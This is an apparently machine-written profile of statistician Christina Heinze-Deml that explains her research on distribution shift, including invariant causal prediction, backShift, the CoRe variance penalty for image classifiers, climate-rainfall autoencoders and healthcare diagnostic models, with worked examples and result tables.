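# Christina Heinze-Deml: from statistics at ETH Zurich to machine learning research at Apple

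## Her career, and the problem of data that change

Christina Heinze-Deml is a German statistician who works as a machine learning researcher at Apple. Much of her research concerns distribution shift, a common problem in which people train a predictive model on data collected under one set of conditions and then use it under another. At ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university where she earned her doctorate, she and her co-authors extended invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes by comparing data collected under different conditions. They also devised a training penalty that makes image classifiers rely less on incidental features. At Apple she has co-written papers on diagnostic models in healthcare and on how well language models follow instructions.

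According to the curriculum vitae in her doctoral thesis, *Computational Causality and Learning from Partitioned Data* (Heinze-Deml, 2018), she studied for a bachelor's in social sciences at Roosevelt Academy, part of Utrecht University in the Netherlands, from 2009 to 2012. She then took a master's in statistics (2012–2014) and a doctorate (2014–2018) at ETH. From 2015 she was also an associate doctoral fellow of the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems. In the last year of her doctorate, she spent January to March at Facebook AI Research in New York and August to November at DeepMind in London. She thanks Léon Bottou, David Lopez-Paz and Martín Arjovsky, among others, for discussions at Facebook.

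Her supervisor, Nicolai Meinshausen, co-wrote all six papers in the thesis, and Jonas Peters, the co-examiner, co-wrote two. Marloes Maathuis wrote a survey of methods that infer causal graphs from data with her and Meinshausen. Brian McWilliams, whom she calls a mentor, worked with them on the two papers about distributed computation. She wrote the papers of 2015 and 2016 under the name Christina Heinze.

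She stayed at ETH's Seminar for Statistics after her doctorate. According to ETH Zurich's *Courses* page, she taught Causality in the spring of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Maathuis had taught the course in 2017 and Meinshausen in 2018. Heinze-Deml also taught Statistical Modelling in the autumn of 2019 and 2021. In the same years, she worked on climate statistics with Meinshausen and the climate scientist Sebastian Sippel.

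The date of her move to Apple is unknown, but it probably falls between the end of 2021 and the spring of 2023. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (Gamella, Taeb and colleagues, 2022), a preprint first posted in November 2022, still gives her an ETH address, though authors often keep the address of the place where they did the work. By May 2023 Apple's research website carried a workshop paper, *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* (Blaas, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which lists her as an author with no outside affiliation. The longer paper, *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024), gives her Apple e-mail address.

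Her latest confirmed position is also at Apple. The company's conference page, *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026* (2026), dated 4 July 2026, includes a paper she wrote with Peters, Meinshausen and others. The page lists ETH as the affiliation for Peters and Meinshausen and lists no outside affiliation for her.

She has no known interview, talk, signed letter or other public statement on AI risk or governance. The nearest item in her curriculum vitae is a technical talk on differential privacy at a 2017 workshop on fairness and privacy in machine learning. Her thesis bibliography includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on AI and global risk, but this does not establish her own view on the subject.

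### A cow on a beach

Statistical methods often assume that observations are independent draws from a single distribution and that future data will come from the same distribution. The thesis deals with data for which this assumption fails. Measurements may come from several countries, experiments or institutions, and each such setting is called an environment. Mixing data from different environments can make a standard analysis misleading, but the differences between environments also provide information that a single uniform dataset would lack.

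Heinze-Deml introduces the problem with two photographs of cows, an example she credits to Pietro Perona. On 1 May 2018 she gave both to the image classifier of Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition as a service. For a cow on a green pasture, the classifier returned "cow" as the most likely label. For a cow on a beach, in the foreground and easy to recognize, the top 20 labels did not include "cow", "cattle", "mammal" or "animal". She attributes this to training data that rarely or never included such a background. A model that learns by association can use anything that tends to accompany the label, such as the grass in many photographs of cows.

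The two pictures illustrate a failure that occurs when the cow stays the same but something that had previously accompanied cows changes. Two pictures and one commercial system are too little evidence to tell how common this failure was, even in 2018.

### Three graphs behind one correlation

To predict which associations will survive a change, we need to know what produces them. Suppose two quantities, X and Y, rise and fall together. X may cause Y, in which case X is a causal parent of Y. Y may cause X, in which case X is a causal child of Y. Or a third quantity Z, called a confounder, may cause both, while neither X nor Y affects the other. Heinze-Deml draws a graph for each case and shows that all three can produce the same scatter of points. No amount of data from that one setting is enough to distinguish them without further assumptions.

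The graphs differ when somebody changes X from outside. Such a change to a variable, or to the way it arises, is called an intervention. In the thesis's example, the intervention adds independent random noise to X, and simple arithmetic shows why the graphs then differ. The slope of the regression line that predicts Y from X equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of X. If, to use invented figures, the covariance is 3.6 and the variance is 4, the slope is 0.9. Suppose the intervention then adds noise with a variance of 4.

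- If Y causes X, or Z causes both, the noise never reaches Y. The covariance stays at 3.6, the variance of X doubles to 8, and the slope falls to 0.45. Anyone still predicting with the old line will be wrong.
- If X causes Y, the noise passes through X into Y. Covariance and variance both double, and the slope is still 0.9.

Only the prediction from the causal parent keeps working. A relation that stays the same across environments is called invariant, and the causal methods in the thesis look for such relations and infer causes from them.

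The argument assumes that an intervention on one variable leaves the mechanisms behind the others unchanged, as Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen explain in their survey. They distinguish interventions that force a variable to a value, as when a biologist knocks out a gene, from those that shift the value it would otherwise have had, as when an inhibitor lowers the amount of a molecule in a cell. A knockout that also disturbs other genes breaks the assumption, unless the analyst models it as an intervention on all the genes it directly affects.

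Confounding is a problem even when no one intervenes. In a simulated example in the thesis, X appears to raise Y when the analyst ignores Z, but to lower it when the analyst compares only cases with the same Z. The remedy is to adjust for the confounder, but which variables to adjust for depends on the graph and the question. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 seemed to disadvantage women until statisticians took departments into account. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments there was a small bias in their favor. Heinze-Deml points out that department is not a confounder here, because gender influences the choice of department and not the reverse. An analyst should leave department out to estimate the total effect of gender on admission, but include it to look for bias in the decisions themselves.

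Even this kind of reasoning is hard to begin when the data are photographs, because there is no obvious variable to adjust for. The inputs are pixels, no column is labelled "background", and a neural network forms its own features in ways that are hard to inspect.

### Average loss and worst loss

The usual way to train a model leaves causes out of it. Let *f* be the model, θ its adjustable parameters, and ℓ a loss that measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest expected loss under the distribution *P* that produced the training data:

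$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

In practice *P* is unknown, so the computer minimizes the average loss over the training examples, usually with a penalty for model complexity. A classifier that relies on grass does well under this objective, because grass helps with most pictures of cows.

Distributionally robust training replaces the single distribution with a set of them, written 𝓕, and minimizes the loss under the worst member of the set:

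$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

If 𝓕 includes pictures of cows on beaches, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows will have a large loss. This problem differs from the one in classical robust statistics, where a small share of the training data is contaminated and the aim is to do well on the clean part. Here the training data may be clean, and the concern is that later data will differ from them.

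The best model then depends on the choice of 𝓕. A model that uses only causal parents remains valid under any intervention on the predictors, but Heinze-Deml notes that it can be less accurate, because effects of the target are often excellent predictors of it. Symptoms, for example, are effects of disease, and a doctor who ignored them would diagnose badly. A model that uses every available association can be more accurate but may fail under interventions. In her thesis, she proposes a middle course, in which the analyst defines 𝓕 by describing the interventions that could realistically happen. That is sensible, but the difficulty is then knowing which changes are realistic.

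Eight years later a paper from Apple and ETH took up that difficulty with the same worst-case objective. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, study cases where the outcome causes the measurements, as a patient's physiological state causes sensor readings. Disturbances that hit only the measurements then carry no information about the outcome, so data without labels are enough to reveal them. One of their two methods computes the average measurements in each environment and records the directions in which these averages move. For a linear model with coefficients β, it minimizes

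$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma\,\beta^\top \mathrm{Var}(K)\,\beta$$

where the first term is the average squared error on the labelled data, K holds the environments' averages, and γ sets how heavily the model pays for relying on directions that move. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the resulting model is also the best one for the worst case over a definite set of shifts, which grows with γ. The set can contain shifts larger than any in the training data. Some competing methods protect only against mixtures of the training environments.

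However, the guarantee does not cover a shift in a direction that never varied during training. The best γ also depends on how far the new environment lies from the old ones, which nobody knows beforehand. Finally, the model assumes that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome, which would be false if one hospital simply had more patients with the disease.

### Data in many hands, and rain over Europe

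The other half of the thesis concerns data that several parties hold. For example, a hospital and an insurer may have different facts about the same people. A joint model would be better than separate ones, partly because one party may hold the confounder that another needs to adjust for, but the combined data may be too large for one machine or too private to share. In DUAL-LOCO (2016), Heinze-Deml, McWilliams and Meinshausen let each party keep its own variables and receive only a compressed version of everyone else's. The compression uses a random projection, which replaces many columns of data with a smaller number of random mixtures that roughly preserve the relations between them. After a single round of communication, each party estimates the coefficients for its own variables. PriDE (2018), a successor by the same three authors, adds a form of differential privacy, a mathematical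 limit on how much the exchanged data can reveal. They tested it on simulated data, climate model output and gene expression data from breast cancer.

After her doctorate, Heinze-Deml returned to climate data, working on a problem that required dealing with confounding directly. Local rainfall varies so much with the weather that a trend due to greenhouse gases is hard to see. Researchers can average out this variation over many simulations of the same century, but high-resolution simulations need a lot of computing power. In *Latent Linear Adjustment Autoencoder v1.0*, Heinze-Deml, Sippel and colleagues (2021) instead predict each day's rainfall from air pressure patterns, which stand in for atmospheric circulation, and subtract the prediction. The remainder should mostly reflect changes that circulation does not explain, such as those from a warmer atmosphere.

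Their model combines a simple linear regression with two more flexible neural networks. One network, the encoder, compresses each rainfall map into a short list of numbers, and the other, the decoder, rebuilds the map from that list. The regression learns to predict the list from air pressure. After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The regression predicts the numbers from pressure, and the decoder turns them into a map of the rain that circulation accounts for. The team trained the model on winter days from nine of 50 simulations of the European climate, at a resolution of about 12 kilometers, and kept the other 41 for testing.

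Global warming may affect both pressure and rainfall and so confound the relationship between them, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues first removed the long-term trend from the pressure data. They report that the method recovers the pattern of forced change from a few simulations, which would otherwise require averaging over all 50. They also warn that the remainder is an imperfect measure of warming's direct effect, since it still contains feedbacks, some natural variability and any circulation not captured by surface pressure. In *Towards a Climate Counterfactual Autoencoder*, later slides on using the model to simulate weather without climate change, Loer calls the design very promising and leaves real observations and extreme events for future work.

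## Finding causes by comparing environments, 2015–2020

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses invariant relations to find the causal parents of one chosen variable, the target, and limits the probability of naming a false parent. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced the method for linear models in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). Three of Heinze-Deml's papers build on their idea.

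### Keep the sets that pass, then intersect

The procedure has three steps.

1. List every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set S, test whether the distribution of the target Y, given the predictors in S, is the same in all environments. Discard S if the test finds a difference at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
3. Output only the predictors that belong to every remaining set.

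For linear models, a quick version of the test fits one regression to the data from all environments together. If the mean or variance of the prediction errors differs between environments, S fails the test.

The proof that this works is short. Let S\* be the set of true causal parents and Ŝ the output. Since S\* really is invariant, a valid test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever S\* passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that one of those sets lacks. Therefore

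$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(S^* \text{ passes}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

Wrongly keeping another set can only shrink the output, and wrongly discarding one cannot add a false parent as long as S\* has passed.

The guarantee depends on S\* being invariant, which requires that no environment changes how the target arises and that no unmeasured variable confounds the target and its parents. The linear version also requires the target to depend linearly on its parents. The analyst does not need to know which variables the interventions affect, or how.

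Peters and colleagues illustrate the method with three predictors and two environments. Here is a similar example with invented figures. X₁ causes X₂, both of them cause Y, and Y causes X₃:

$$X_2 = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = Y + \text{noise}$$

X₁ and each noise term have mean 0 and variance 1. In the second environment, an experimenter sets X₂ at random, also with variance 1, so it no longer depends on X₁. With unlimited data, the best linear predictions of Y are as follows.

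| Predictors used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (variance of Y is 6) | 0 (variance of Y is 3) | No |
| X₁ | 2X₁ | X₁ | No |
| X₂ | 1.5X₂ | X₂ | No |
| X₃ | 0.86X₃ | 0.75X₃ | No |
| X₁, X₂ | X₁ + X₂ | X₁ + X₂ | Yes |
| X₁, X₃ | 0.67X₁ + 0.67X₃ | 0.33X₁ + 0.67X₃ | No |
| X₂, X₃ | 0.6X₂ + 0.6X₃ | 0.33X₂ + 0.67X₃ | No |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 0.5X₃ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 0.5X₃ | Yes |

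The two sets that pass share only X₁ and X₂, which are the true parents. Adding X₃ to them would halve the variance of the prediction error, but the method excludes X₃ because a set without it also passes.

The answer depends on which variable the experimenter disturbs. If the experimenter had disturbed X₁ instead, every set containing X₁ would have passed, and the output would have been X₁ alone, which is correct but incomplete. Disturbing only X₃ would have left Y unchanged, so the empty set would have passed and the output would have been empty.

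Small and empty outputs are the main practical weakness of ICP. Peters and colleagues reply that an empty output is correct when the data cannot identify the causes. They also prove that the output is complete under certain conditions, such as when each predictor receives its own intervention in a linear model with normally distributed noise. In some graphs, including the one above, a single intervention on the right parent is usually enough.

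### Few errors, few discoveries

Peters and colleagues measured the effect of this caution in 100 simulated scenarios, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP kept the probability of naming a false parent at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method had a probability of 40% or more in some scenarios. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from noise that is not normally distributed.

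They also tried ICP on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Some of the deletions served as the second environment, and the team held back others to check the results. The team counted a cause-and-effect pair as correct if deleting the first gene pushed the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. ICP produced eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and no competing method got more than two of its top eight pairs right. This is good evidence that the method can find real effects, though eight pairs is a small sample. When the team relaxed its requirement for how well a model must fit, only nine of 21 pairs were correct.

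If an environment changes the target's own mechanism, even the true parents fail the test. Peters and colleagues show that usually no other set is invariant either, so with enough data the output is empty rather than wrong. A hidden confounder can do more damage, because the output may then include an indirect cause of the target in place of a direct one, though it should still exclude effects of the target. Both results assume faithfulness, which roughly means that causal effects do not cancel each other exactly.

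Peters and colleagues also suggest a way to handle interventions on the target. If the analyst can put an upper limit on how many environments these interventions affected, a set can pass when it is invariant in all but that many environments. More sets will pass this weaker test, so their intersection will tend to shrink.

### When the relations are not linear

The guarantee can fail if the analyst uses linear tests on data with nonlinear relations. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) gives an example in which Y depends on the difference between the squares of its two parents. A linear regression of Y on these parents is not invariant, so the test rejects the true set of causes, while a regression on a more distant cause passes. In another example, with carefully tuned functions, the output includes an effect of Y.

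They therefore replace the comparison of regression lines with a more general condition:

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S$$

The formula means that Y is independent of the environment E given the predictors in S, so once we know those predictors, also knowing E doesn't help us predict Y. The rest of the procedure stays the same. E can also be a continuous quantity, such as time.

The difficulty is that conditional independence is hard to test. The paper cites a proof by Shah and Peters that no useful test can keep its false alarm rate below α without further assumptions about the data. Heinze-Deml and her co-authors respond by comparing six kinds of test, each of which assumes that the relations are simple in some way:

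- A kernel test looks for general forms of dependence between Y and E after accounting for the predictors.
- A residual prediction test checks whether anything still predicts the errors of a nonlinear regression.
- Another test predicts the environment with and without Y, to see whether Y helps.
- A fourth predicts Y with and without the environment. It misses changes that affect only the spread of the noise.
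- The invariant residual distribution test fits one nonlinear model to all the data and compares its errors between environments. It assumes that the noise has a constant spread.
- A quantile test estimates a high or low threshold for Y and checks whether Y crosses it equally often in every environment.

They ran all six on simulated data from a graph with six variables, taking each variable in turn as the target. They scored each output by its Jaccard similarity to the target's true set of parents, which is the number of variables in both sets divided by the number in either. The score is 1 when the sets match and 0 when they share no variables.

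All six methods kept the average rate of false parents below or very close to 5%. The average similarity was about 0.4 for most methods, but this overstates how well they found parents, because two of the six targets have none and an empty output is perfect for those. A baseline that almost always returned the empty set did not score much lower. The best scores were about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three. The residual distribution test was the most reliable, since one version of it was always the best or close to the best, but it works only when the environments are separate categories.

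For one target, going from 2,000 to 5,000 observations made the results worse, because small biases in the fitted curves became statistically significant and the tests rejected the true set of parents too often. The error rate can stay low despite this problem, since wrongly rejecting the true set often leads to an empty output, which contains no false parents. Heinze-Deml and colleagues recommend the linear version when there are strong reasons to believe the relations are linear, because they expect it to find more parents.

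### Child mortality and fertility

The paper's main application is explaining why birth rates differ between countries. The United Nations data include nine possible causes of a country's fertility rate, among them infant mortality, under-five mortality, GDP per capita and the share of people living in cities. The six environments are continents. This choice requires the assumption that a continent affects fertility only through the nine measured variables.

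At α = 0.1, with the quantile test, three sets passed:

- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No variable is in all three sets, so ICP returns an empty set. But each of the three contains one of the two measures of child mortality, which are so closely correlated that either can often stand in for the other. To capture this, the paper introduces defining sets to causal discovery. A defining set shares at least one variable with every set that passed, and no smaller part of it does. With probability at least 1−α, the set of true parents is among those that passed, so at least one member of a defining set is a parent. Infant and under-five mortality form one of seven defining sets here. The data therefore suggest that child mortality is a cause, but they do not show which measure matters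 or whether both do.

The same reasoning gives confidence bands for the size of an effect. The analyst fits a curve with a band around it for each set that passed, then combines the bands. The true parents are rejected with probability at most α, and their band misses the true effect with probability at most α, so the combined band covers the effect with probability at least 1−2α. For Nigeria in 1993, changing only one of the mortality measures gave no consistent effect, but when both rose together, every accepted model predicted higher fertility. The team then asked how fertility would change if African countries in 2013 had Europe's average child mortality. For most of them, the whole interval indicated lower fertility.

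To check the intervals, the team left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility had changed in its countries between 1973 and 2008. The table shows the share of intervals that contained the real change. The random forest, a standard prediction method, used all nine variables. The last column is based only on the average change on the other continents.

| Intended coverage | Nonlinear ICP | Random forest | Average change elsewhere |
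|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 76% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 71% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 61% | 68% |
| 50% | 58% | 32% | 36% |

Of the three methods, only nonlinear ICP met its target at every level, though the simple average also met its target at the 95% level. Part of nonlinear ICP's advantage probably comes from its wider intervals, since the random forest's intervals were typically much narrower in the African comparison.

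Even with good coverage, concluding that child mortality is a cause requires assuming that the data include all the important causes, which the authors say "can and should be debated". For example, the data do not measure the spread of new ideas about family size, which is a rival explanation. The finding does agree with a 1995 study of Iran by Adrian Raftery and colleagues, who concluded that reduced child mortality was the key factor there. Fertility in Iran had begun to fall by 1959, before most of the change in ideas, which came in 1967 or later.

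### Feedback and hidden confounders

Standard ICP does not allow feedback loops that include the target, and hidden confounders can undermine it. Heinze-Deml had already worked on both problems in *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015), a method that estimates the whole causal graph instead of the parents of one target. The method assumes that all effects are linear and that each environment adds random shifts to some of the variables. Users don't need to know which variables are shifted or how strongly.

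Let B be the matrix of causal effects that we want to find and I the identity matrix. If Σⱼ is the covariance matrix of the measurements in environment j, then

$$(I-B)\,\Sigma_j\,(I-B)^\top = C_j + N$$

Here Cⱼ is the covariance of the shifts in that environment, and N is the covariance of the background noise, including the influence of hidden confounders. The method assumes that N is the same everywhere, so subtracting the equation for another environment k removes it:

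$$(I-B)\,(\Sigma_j-\Sigma_k)\,(I-B)^\top = C_j - C_k$$

If the shifts to different variables are uncorrelated, the right-hand side is a diagonal matrix, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The next step, called joint diagonalization, is to find one matrix, I−B, that makes all such differences diagonal at once. The last step is to reorder and rescale its rows to find a solution in which the feedback is weak enough for the system to settle.

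backShift needs at least three environments, one of which can be ordinary data without interventions. Two environments give only one difference, which many matrices can make diagonal. With three or more, the answer is unique if the relative strength of the shifts varies enough between environments. In simulations without hidden variables, backShift recovered the correct graph from 1,000 observations. With hidden variables, it added two false edges, which disappeared when the team made the interventions stronger.

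Rothenhäusler and colleagues then applied backShift to measurements of signalling molecules in single cells, taken under nine experimental conditions with about 800 cells each. Most of the edges it found, including two feedback loops, had appeared in earlier studies. Five edges pointed the opposite way from earlier results, and three were new. The model may not suit these experiments well, because many of the chemicals change a molecule's activity rather than simply shifting its amount. Such a mismatch can be detected because it leaves large values off the diagonal. In four of the seven conditions with known targets, the largest violation involved the targeted molecule, although the method had not used the targets as input.

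The financial example covers three stock indices between 2000 and 2012. The team divided the daily returns into 74 overlapping blocks of 61 days, treated each block as an environment and estimated where outside shocks had entered. The method traced the dot-com crash of 2001 to the technology index NASDAQ, the crisis of 2008 to the American S&P 500, and the fall of August 2011 to the German DAX. These results match the usual account of the three downturns, but they are weaker evidence than the yeast experiment because nobody can intervene on a stock market to check them.

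### Comparing eleven methods

Every method of this kind relies on assumptions, so it matters how each one performs when its assumptions are false. In *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen compared eleven methods on simulated data. Some, such as the PC algorithm, build a graph from tests of conditional independence, while others search for the graph with the best score. Of the eleven, only backShift allows both hidden variables and feedback loops, but it needs data from several environments with shift interventions.

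The simulations covered 842 combinations of conditions, with 20 random graphs for each. The graphs had between 2 and 100 variables, and the datasets had between 500 and 10,000 observations. Many included hidden variables, feedback or nonlinear relations that violated a method's assumptions. One of the main questions was whether a method could detect that one variable caused another, directly or indirectly.

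Methods that were variants of each other, such as PC and a rank-based version of it, had similar error rates across the conditions. LiNGAM and backShift differed most from the rest. This suggests that in real data, agreement between PC and backShift should support a result more than agreement between PC and its rank-based version, which adds little. The authors chose the best settings for each method after seeing the results, so the reported error rates are somewhat optimistic. They found that the ranking of the methods depended little on those settings.

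### Choosing the next experiment

When ICP returns an empty output, researchers who can run experiments can choose interventions that are more likely to reveal the parents. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, choose these interventions step by step. After each experiment, the analyst runs ICP on all the data so far and uses the sets that passed to decide which variable to intervene on next.

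Their theory describes what happens to stable sets, which are sets of predictors that block every path in the causal graph from the interventions to the target. Under an assumption that they adopt, these are exactly the sets that ICP would keep with unlimited data. Once an experimenter intervenes directly on a parent, it belongs to every stable set, so it appears in the output. The aim is therefore to find the parents and intervene on them, and the paper offers three ways to narrow the search:

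- Consider only the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. An ordinary regression can estimate it.
- Drop a variable for good if disturbing it leaves the distribution of the target unchanged, because it cannot then be a cause.
- Skip a variable for one round if it belongs to fewer than half of the sets that passed. A true parent always belongs to at least half of the stable sets, but errors in the tests can hide this for a while.

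The analyst can combine these rules and then pick at random from the variables that remain. In simulations with linear models, the resulting strategies beat purely random choice across a wide range of settings. They also keep ICP's guarantee if the analyst plans T rounds and runs each test at level α/T, so the final output still contains only true parents with probability at least 1−α. Planning more rounds than necessary can slow the search, because a stricter level makes it harder to reject wrong sets.

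## Predictors that survive a change of conditions, 2017–2024

Invariant causal prediction needs named variables and data sorted by environment. A collection of photographs usually has neither, but it may contain several pictures of the same object. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017; journal version 2021), Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use these repeated pictures to train image classifiers that rely less on features likely to change. Their method, CoRe, adds a conditional variance penalty to ordinary training.

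### Core and style features

The paper divides the features behind an image into core features and style features. For any given label, the distribution of core features stays the same across environments, while that of style features, such as brightness, pose or image quality, can change. If the task is to tell adults from children, height is a core feature and posture is a style feature.

In the paper's causal graph, the label influences both core and style features, which together produce the pixels. Because the pixels are effects of the label, a method that predicts only from causal parents would have no pixels to use. A classifier that used only core features would still keep its accuracy under any change of style, but the training data don't identify which features are core and which are style.

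Repeated pictures supply that information. The model assumes that an object's identity and label fix its core features, so two pictures of the same person with the same label can differ only in style. CoRe groups such pictures and minimizes

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{v_1(\theta)+\dots+v_m(\theta)}{m}$$

Here L is the average loss over the training images, m is the number of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance vⱼ is the average squared distance between the predictions in group j and their mean. For classifiers, the prediction is the logit, the raw score that a network converts into a probability. An image with no partner forms its own group and adds nothing to the penalty, so only a small share of the images needs identity information.

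Suppose a network gives logits a and b to two photographs of one person wearing glasses. Each logit lies |a−b|/2 from their average, so the variance within the group is (a−b)²/4. If a sharp photograph gets a logit of 1 and a blurred one gets 5, the variance is 4, but it is zero if both get 3. A network that uses blur as a sign of glasses will give the two photographs different logits, and a large λ penalizes that difference heavily. A standard complexity penalty also shrinks the differences between people.

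### What the theorems guarantee

The first of two theorems covers arbitrarily large changes in style for logistic regression, a one-layer classifier. It assumes that style features affect the pixels linearly and vary in every direction during training, and that there are enough repeated pictures to cover every dimension of style. As the amount of data and λ both grow without limit, the worst-case loss approaches the lowest that any such classifier can reach. Without the penalty, the worst-case loss is infinite because the fitted model gives style some weight, so a large enough change in style produces an arbitrarily large error.

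The second theorem covers small shifts and more general models. Let ξ be the largest shift we want to guard against, measured relative to how much style normally varies within a group. Then, approximately,

$$\text{worst-case loss}\;\approx\;\text{training loss}+\sqrt{\xi}\times\text{average within-group standard deviation of the loss}$$

This suggests setting λ to √ξ, so guarding against larger shifts requires a stronger penalty. The approximation assumes unlimited data and little variation in style within groups. It also applies to the standard deviation of the loss, whereas most of the experiments penalize the variance of the logits. On one small dataset, the team found no significant difference between four versions of the penalty.

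Neither theorem covers a deep network facing a large shift, which is the case in most of the experiments.

### Glasses, elephants and a legend about tanks

In the main experiments, the team paired a misleading cue with the label in training and reversed the pairing in testing. For the glasses task, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They lowered the image quality of every training picture that showed glasses, then tested the network on pictures where only those without glasses were low quality. A person can barely see the difference in quality.

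The table gives error rates without and with the penalty. "Repeats" counts the pictures beyond the first in each group.

| Task and misleading cue | Training images | Repeats | Cue unchanged | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none; image quality | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2% → 13% | 65% → 28% |
| Adult or child in stick figures; movement | 20,000 | 50 | 3% → 4% | 41% → 9% |
| Man or woman; glasses | 16,982 | 500 | 2% → 6% | 39% → 24% |
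| Horse or elephant; color | 1,850 | 250 | 24% → 30% | 52% → 30% |

The penalty improves accuracy in every reversed test but reduces it somewhat in every unchanged one. If all errors matter equally, it lowers the average error in three of the four tasks only when the probability of a full reversal exceeds roughly 21% to 23%. In the fourth task, the stick figures, a probability of 3% is enough. The reversals are artificial, and a real change of conditions may be milder.

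The results also depend on which images are grouped together. In the glasses task, the repeats were different photographs of the same person, which also varied in pose, lighting and much else. When the team instead paired each picture with a copy of itself at another image quality, the error in the reversed test fell from 28% to 13%. Ordinary training on the same extra copies did not noticeably reduce the error, because glasses were still associated with low image quality in the copies. When the task was to tell men from women, the error rose from 24% to 36% if all the repeats showed men.

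The elephant test is based on the children's book about Elmer, a patchwork elephant whom children recognize despite his colors. The team added grayscale copies of 250 elephant pictures, which differed little from the originals because elephants are nearly gray already. In the reversed test, the horses were gray and the elephants reddish brown. With the penalty, the error hardly depended on color, but at 30% it was still high for a choice between two animals.

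Better features reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the team used features from Inception V3, a large network already trained on other images, the error in the reversed test of men and women was 30% without the penalty and 22% with it.

The glasses experiment imitates a story that Heinze-Deml calls the "Russian tank legend" in her thesis. A system learned to distinguish Russian from American tanks with high accuracy, but only because the photographs of Russian tanks were of poor quality. The thesis cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk only in a footnote, for "a different version of this story". Another version of the CoRe paper replaces the legend with a documented case, in which systems that seemed to recognize gender from the iris relied largely on mascara.

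### Rotated and shifted images

Sometimes the developer knows which changes to expect and can create the repeats. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml studied rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of objects) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

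They tested each image under 775 combinations of rotation and shift, and counted it as correct in the worst case only if the network classified all versions correctly. In training, they either changed each image at random or tried ten random changes and kept the worst. The penalty then measured the difference between the network's predictions for the changed image and the original. The table shows accuracy in percent.

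| Training method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, original | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random changes | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random changes and penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Worst of ten changes | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst of ten changes and penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Specialized network, random changes | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

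The specialized network has rotations and reflections built into its design. Ordinary networks trained with the penalty did better in the worst case than this network on both datasets, and the version with random changes takes less computation because it doesn't search for the worst change. Yang and colleagues chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test images, so these results are somewhat optimistic. They report that a wide range of λ values still beat training without the penalty.

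They also prove that robustness need not reduce accuracy on the original images if the changes never affect the correct label and the data are unlimited. On SVHN, accuracy on the original images rose slightly, which they attribute to house numbers already appearing at various angles in the data. On CIFAR-10, the most robust methods lost one or two percentage points compared with standard training, so a trade-off can remain when data are limited.

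### When age belongs in the diagnosis

The aim in all these experiments is to stop predictions from depending on something. The healthcare work at Apple examines cases where that aim is mistaken. Blaas and colleagues presented a first version as a long talk at a 2023 workshop on trustworthy machine learning for healthcare, and a longer preprint followed in 2024.

Let Y be a disease, X a measurement such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), and V a fact about the patient such as age or body mass index. The disease affects the measurement, and V affects both, so the causal graph has the arrows V → Y, V → X and Y → X. A new hospital may have older patients, which changes the distribution of V. The analysis assumes that nothing else changes, so people of a given age are as likely to have the disease as before, and the same combination of age and disease produces the same distribution of measurements.

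Under these assumptions, Blaas and colleagues show that a prediction from X and V together remains valid, while a prediction from X alone generally doesn't. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(Y\mid X,V)=\frac{P(X\mid Y,V)\,P(Y\mid V)}{\sum_{y}P(X\mid y,V)\,P(y\mid V)}$$

Every term on the right stays the same when the mix of patients changes, because the overall distribution of V does not appear there. But to predict from X alone, we have to average over V, so the prediction depends on how common each value of V is.

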